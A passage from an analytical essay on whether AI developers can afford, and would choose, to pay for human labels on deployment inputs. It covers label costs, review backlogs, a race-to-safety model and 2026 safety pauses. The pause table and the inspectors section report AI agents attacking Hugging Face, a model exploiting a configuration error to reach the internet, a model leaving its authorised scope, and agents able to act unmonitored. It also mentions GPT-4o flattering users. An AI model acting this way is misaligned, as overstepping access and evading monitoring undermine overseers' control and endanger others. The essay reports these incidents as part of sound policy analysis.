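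The only figure for individual developers is less reliable. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a post on a recruiting company's blog, cites *Time* magazine for an estimate that each major developer spends about $1 billion a year on training data made by people. Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing show operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure (Reuters, *Anthropic's IPO filings*, 2026). If Anthropic spent $1 billion on data made by people that year, it would account for about 8 per cent of those expenses.

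Computing costs have risen quickly since then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Half a year of human data at the 2025 rate would cost $500 million, about a twelfth of that $5.93 billion. Labels are therefore a large expense, but a developer could double its spending on them without greatly changing its total costs.

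Most of these purchases probably aren't labels on deployment inputs. In Katya's first project, for instance, workers invented questions that a user might ask. Her second project came closer, with workers rating whether a chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone in conversations with what looked like real users, many of them people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. So developers already pay people to label real conversations, but the published totals don't show how many conversations are labelled.

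Developers also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent attempts a task and a program usually marks the result. The published totals don't separate this spending from spending on labels. Mercor expects demand for environments to grow, and in July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. Once built, an environment can mark any number of attempts with almost no extra human work. However, it covers only the situations its designer thought of, so the developer still relies on the agent generalising to whatever users do.

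The marking programs need checking too. According to Guixingren Pro, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after an audit of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Finding those faults took careful review, even though programming is one of the easiest kinds of work to mark automatically.

### Labels from AI systems

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label cost about 67 cents and an AI label about 6 cents. The human figure was based on a typical example of 304 words and Google Cloud's annotation price of about 11 cents per 50 words. The estimates excluded the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeller.

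According to Lambert's 2026 figures, a human preference label costs at least $1 and an AI one costs less than 1 cent. That makes the human label more than 100 times as expensive, up from 11 times in the earlier comparison, though the two comparisons cover different tasks. Lambert expects the quality of AI labels at a given price to keep improving, while the price of human labour stays roughly the same.

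Cheaper AI labels are not necessarily as useful as human ones. Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a developer collects more labels, but a shared bias remains. If an AI labeller always favours the more confident answer, collecting more of its labels will teach the model that preference more reliably.

An AI labeller substitutes its own probability of preferring one answer for a human's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reports that the results can match those from human labels on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. It also describes methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and can provably recover human preferences under certain assumptions. With $10,000, a developer could buy 900,000 AI labels at a cent each and 1,000 human labels at a dollar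 each to check the AI labels for bias.

Adding AI labels to human ones may not improve a model, though. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on both kinds won 46 to 48 per cent of comparisons with a model trained on human labels alone. Lambert recommends AI feedback to developers who are just starting, and expects larger operations to add human feedback later.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

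AI systems can label an answer in seconds, but people often can't start straight away. Mercor, which hires contractors for AI training projects, can recruit quickly. The introductory meeting for one contractor's second project was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract. But her first project had stopped without warning two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A developer that wants new labels every week needs a steadier arrangement.

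The clearest measurements of what happens to human review come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. Ten months after the target was set, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

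| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | About twice as many |
| Share with any human review | Fell from 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | Fell from about 39% to 21% |
| Share with an AI review | Rose from about 19% to 84% |

At their original pace and thoroughness, reviewers could have handled less than half of the new volume, and the backlog would have grown every day. Instead, the company passed much of the work to AI reviewers. The median human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

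The remaining human review also took longer when AI had written the code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company attributed to AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time probably wasn't due to more rework.

Less human review did no obvious harm. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. This supports the critics who think developers need less human judgement. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code. They also treat the rise in output as an upper limit for other firms, because their results come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

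Open-source projects can close changes quickly with little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed AI-assisted changes sooner than changes people made alone, and closed most of the AI-assisted ones without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it.

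Code review is mainly for deciding what to accept, not for training a model, but a developer that wants to label everything its system produces will face the same shortage of reviewers. Labelling a random sample avoids this. In He and colleagues' study, people at the company still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, even though the percentage they commented on fell. If the company had chosen some of those at random from all its pull requests, it could have measured their overall quality.

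Writing code has also become cheap compared with checking it. In April 2026, developers at the company spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code, their main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request. At $167 an hour, $19 would pay for about seven minutes of an expert's time.

### Labelling ChatGPT's traffic

ChatGPT's users sent more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, up from a billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. That is the newest published count, and the number has probably risen. OpenAI has since reported that users send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

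At $1 per label, labelling every prompt would cost $2.5 billion a day, or over $900 billion a year, which no developer could afford. Labelling one prompt in 100,000 would cost $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of the $1 billion a year in Lu's estimate.

The table repeats the calculation for judgements that need an expert at $167 an hour. It assumes half an hour for a difficult answer and three hours for a long agent task, where the reviewer may have to read files and commands to see what the agent did. The last column shows a smaller sample of 1,000 a day, which is still enough for a useful check.

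| What people judge | Price per label | All 2.5 billion, per day | 25,000 a day, per year | 1,000 a day, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer | $1 | $2.5 billion | $9 million | $365,000 |
| An answer that needs an expert | $83 | $208 billion | $760 million | $30 million |
| A long agent task | $500 | $1.25 trillion | $4.6 billion | $180 million |

The bottom two rows overstate what a developer would spend to label ChatGPT prompts, given how people used it in 2025. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, and few of those would need a specialist. If one sampled prompt in 20 went to a specialist and the rest cost $1 each, labelling 25,000 a day would cost about $47 million a year. But $1 may be too little for a message near the end of a long conversation, because the labeller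 has to read the earlier messages too.

Labelling everything with AI would also be expensive. At a cent per label, covering all 2.5 billion prompts would cost $25 million a day, or about $9 billion a year, which is more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The price could be well below a cent, especially with a small model, but labelling a long agent session would cost more than labelling a short answer.

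Finding enough experts to judge long agent tasks may be harder than paying them. Judging 25,000 tasks a day at three hours each would take about 13,000 experts working 40 hours a week. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work through it in a typical week, and many of them presumably work part-time. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers already want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. A sample of 1,000 tasks a day would need about 525 full-time experts. Even then, an agent that finishes a task in minutes would have moved on to many others before anyone had judged the first.

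## Whether developers would pay for a costlier method

A large developer can afford to label a sample of its deployment inputs, but it may choose not to. Critics argue that a rival that skips the labels spends less and releases sooner, and no law or agreement requires it to buy them. Customers can't tell which company paid for careful labels, because both products look equally good until something goes wrong. They conclude that a developer that kept buying labels would lose customers to rivals that didn't, until it stopped too.

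The argument fails if any of these claims is false. If labels make the product better, a rival that skips them loses customers. If customers or inspectors can see the difference, they can reward developers who use labels. If a law requires labels, every developer has to pay for them. The size of the cost also matters, since a company might accept a 1 per cent disadvantage but not a 30 per cent one.

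### A race between teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the pressure to skimp on safety when n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

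Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all of them choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

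s = µ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if that number is 1 or more.

With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 1/2 and five teams on 1/5, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If µ is 5 instead, the five teams take full precautions, because the one point a team gains by skipping them all is now small compared with the differences in capability. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that developers will reject a safer method if it puts them at any disadvantage. Teams take full precautions when the disadvantage is relatively small and cut back when it is large.

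That result depends on the teams not knowing one another's capabilities. If every team knows them, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, µ at 5 and e at 1, the risk of disaster is then about 39 per cent. Two leaders who know they are nearly level will skimp even on precautions that take little effort. AI developers publish test results and release models every few months, so they probably resemble the informed teams more than the uninformed ones.

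The model describes a single race with one winner, whereas developers sell products year after year. It also assumes that precautions slow a team down. Labels mostly cost money, and a company can often collect them while other work continues, so the model may overstate the pressure to drop them.

### How much developers might spend

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, was more pessimistic than Christiano in a discussion between them in December 2022. He believed developers were in a race to the bottom. Christiano expected them to put 5 to 50 per cent of total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 per cent. They disagreed less about delays. Christiano thought concern about safety would delay AI by three to six months if the risks were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case that was heading for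 disaster. Alfour accepted this, largely because the leading companies were already worried.

Alfour was more concerned that the money would achieve little. He thought that funders would struggle to recognise good alignment work, and that outsiders could not easily tell it apart from spending on public relations. This objection applies less to labels than to most safety research, because a company can have a second person judge the same answers and can measure whether training on the labels reduces errors. But these checks only work for faults that the labellers can recognise.

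By a rough estimate, human-made data accounts for 8 per cent of Anthropic's expenses, which is above Alfour's range. This doesn't prove him wrong, because developers buy much of that data to make their models more capable.

### Labels that pay for themselves

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends his work at OpenAI against critics who say it made AI more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. If those critics are right about the profits, companies have a commercial reason to buy labels.

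One commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and valued the effect at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought this estimate was far too high. He had seen only modest differences between a version of GPT-3.5 with RLHF and one that had learned from examples. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily try, and that training it on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. But someone would have had to write or select those dialogues, so the product needed human judgement with or without RLHF.

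Christiano also expected companies to adopt RLHF eventually wherever it fixed a problem they had. Cursor and Meta have since trained on data from live use and reported better commercial results. Paying for labels like these is an ordinary business expense rather than an extra cost of safety.

Other labels correct faults that users don't notice, such as a security flaw in code that runs, or faults that users like. Users who tried the GPT-4o update liked it partly because it flattered them, so a company that paid reviewers to mark flattery down might lose some of those users to a rival. A company might also get little benefit from labels against very rare failures until one happened in public. The argument that competition will eliminate costly labels is much stronger for these kinds than for labels in general.

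### What outsiders can see

Customers can't inspect labels, but they and job seekers may hear about a company's practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

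According to the commentary, candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. The pressure also works best on practices that are easy to describe. A company could advertise that it labels a random sample of real sessions and publishes the error rate, but if it only used the labels internally, hardly anyone outside would notice when it stopped.

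Inspectors can see more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

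### Rules for every rival

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately. Amodei wants a law to require this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes five principles for US legislation that he proposed on 30 November 2026. They cover risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on how fast the most capable models advance. They do not include a duty to label deployment inputs, although evaluators inside a company could presumably check whether it labels them.

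OpenAI made its own proposal the same day, which would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards before reaching each new level of capability. According to the fuller Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, OpenAI didn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The article also reports that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. An agreement to label a fixed share of traffic might raise fewer legal concerns because it wouldn't restrict output, but companies would still want a lawyer's opinion.

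The US may not pass an AI law soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

A US law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This concern applies to a rule that delays US developers by a year, but much less to one that delays them by a few weeks or costs them a few million dollars.

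### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best evidence that there is a limit to what a company will give up for safety comes from Anthropic. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

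Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its frontier competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The first commitment is much like the race model, where the leader's precautions depend on its lead.

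Under another provision, more relevant to labels, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at a similar cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything, however. So if a rival showed that labelling deployment inputs greatly reduced catastrophic risk, Anthropic would have to try to achieve a similar reduction, provided it could do so for about the same money.

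The change was smaller than some headlines suggested. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, agrees that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but adds that it did not lower any existing safeguard. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that the old policy had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, an idea introduced in an April revision that Anthropic described as mostly a clarification.

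Anthropic refused to promise that it would bear any cost alone, but it has accepted some costs. Since May 2025 it has used classifiers to check user inputs and model outputs and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce these safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It also says some other companies have added similar classifiers.

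Anthropic's spending on classifiers is the closest parallel to a labelling budget, because a company pays for classifiers as long as it runs the product. This spending is evidence against the claim that any extra cost makes a safer method uncompetitive, although Anthropic gives no figure for it. But companies have an unusually strong reason to avoid helping someone build a biological weapon, and they might be less willing to pay to find out how often their models give bad advice.

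### Delays in 2026

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their most advanced models.

| Developer and month | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and its unreleased model Astra showed signs of critical cyber capabilities |
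| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

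OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the reasons for the August pause, and Axios reported its length in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety. The Tribune reported the length of the September pause in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters covered the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

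Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is the best evidence that a developer would accept a delay for the sake of safety, because no incident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted to hold itself to a higher standard. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, that more than 100 other employees were also changing jobs, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

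OpenAI also says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day"). Both companies are describing their own actions, and both have an interest in looking responsible. The pauses may also have set them back less than their lengths suggest. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which made up for some of the lost time. A Bulgarian article based on CNBC's reporting, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control"), notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic had released two earlier in November.

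Investors don't seem to have reacted badly to the announcement, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic went public. Its shares rose that day, by 5 per cent according to the Bulgarian article and 16 per cent according to UA.News. But the price was already recovering from an early drop, and a broker recommended the shares the same day. UA.News also cites a Yahoo Finance warning that a delay beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

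These decisions aren't direct evidence of whether developers would pay for labels. Three of the four followed an incident or a worrying test result, when carrying on could have led to another break-in or more damaging publicity. Much of the work during the pauses was on security, which also protects a company's own property. A delay is temporary, and because it is public it can earn a company credit, whereas labelling deployment inputs is a monthly cost that continues even when nothing has gone wrong and outsiders aren't paying attention.

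The delays suggest that money itself wouldn't be a serious obstacle. Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of about $2 billion every six weeks in the first half of 2026. If its delay wasted even 5 per cent of that, it lost about $100 million, more than twice the estimated $47 million a year for labelling 25,000 ChatGPT prompts a day. A developer that accepts such a delay could easily afford to label that many prompts.

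### Reasons developers have given

Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, mainly for more boring reasons than competition. He considered using simulated feedback for OpenAI's first project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. The project was surprisingly successful.

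Developers that later trained on fresh labels or live use have mostly given quality as their reason. Meta wanted to keep its reward models accurate, and Cursor wanted feedback from real users. Neither reason would lead a company to pay for labels on faults its users never notice.
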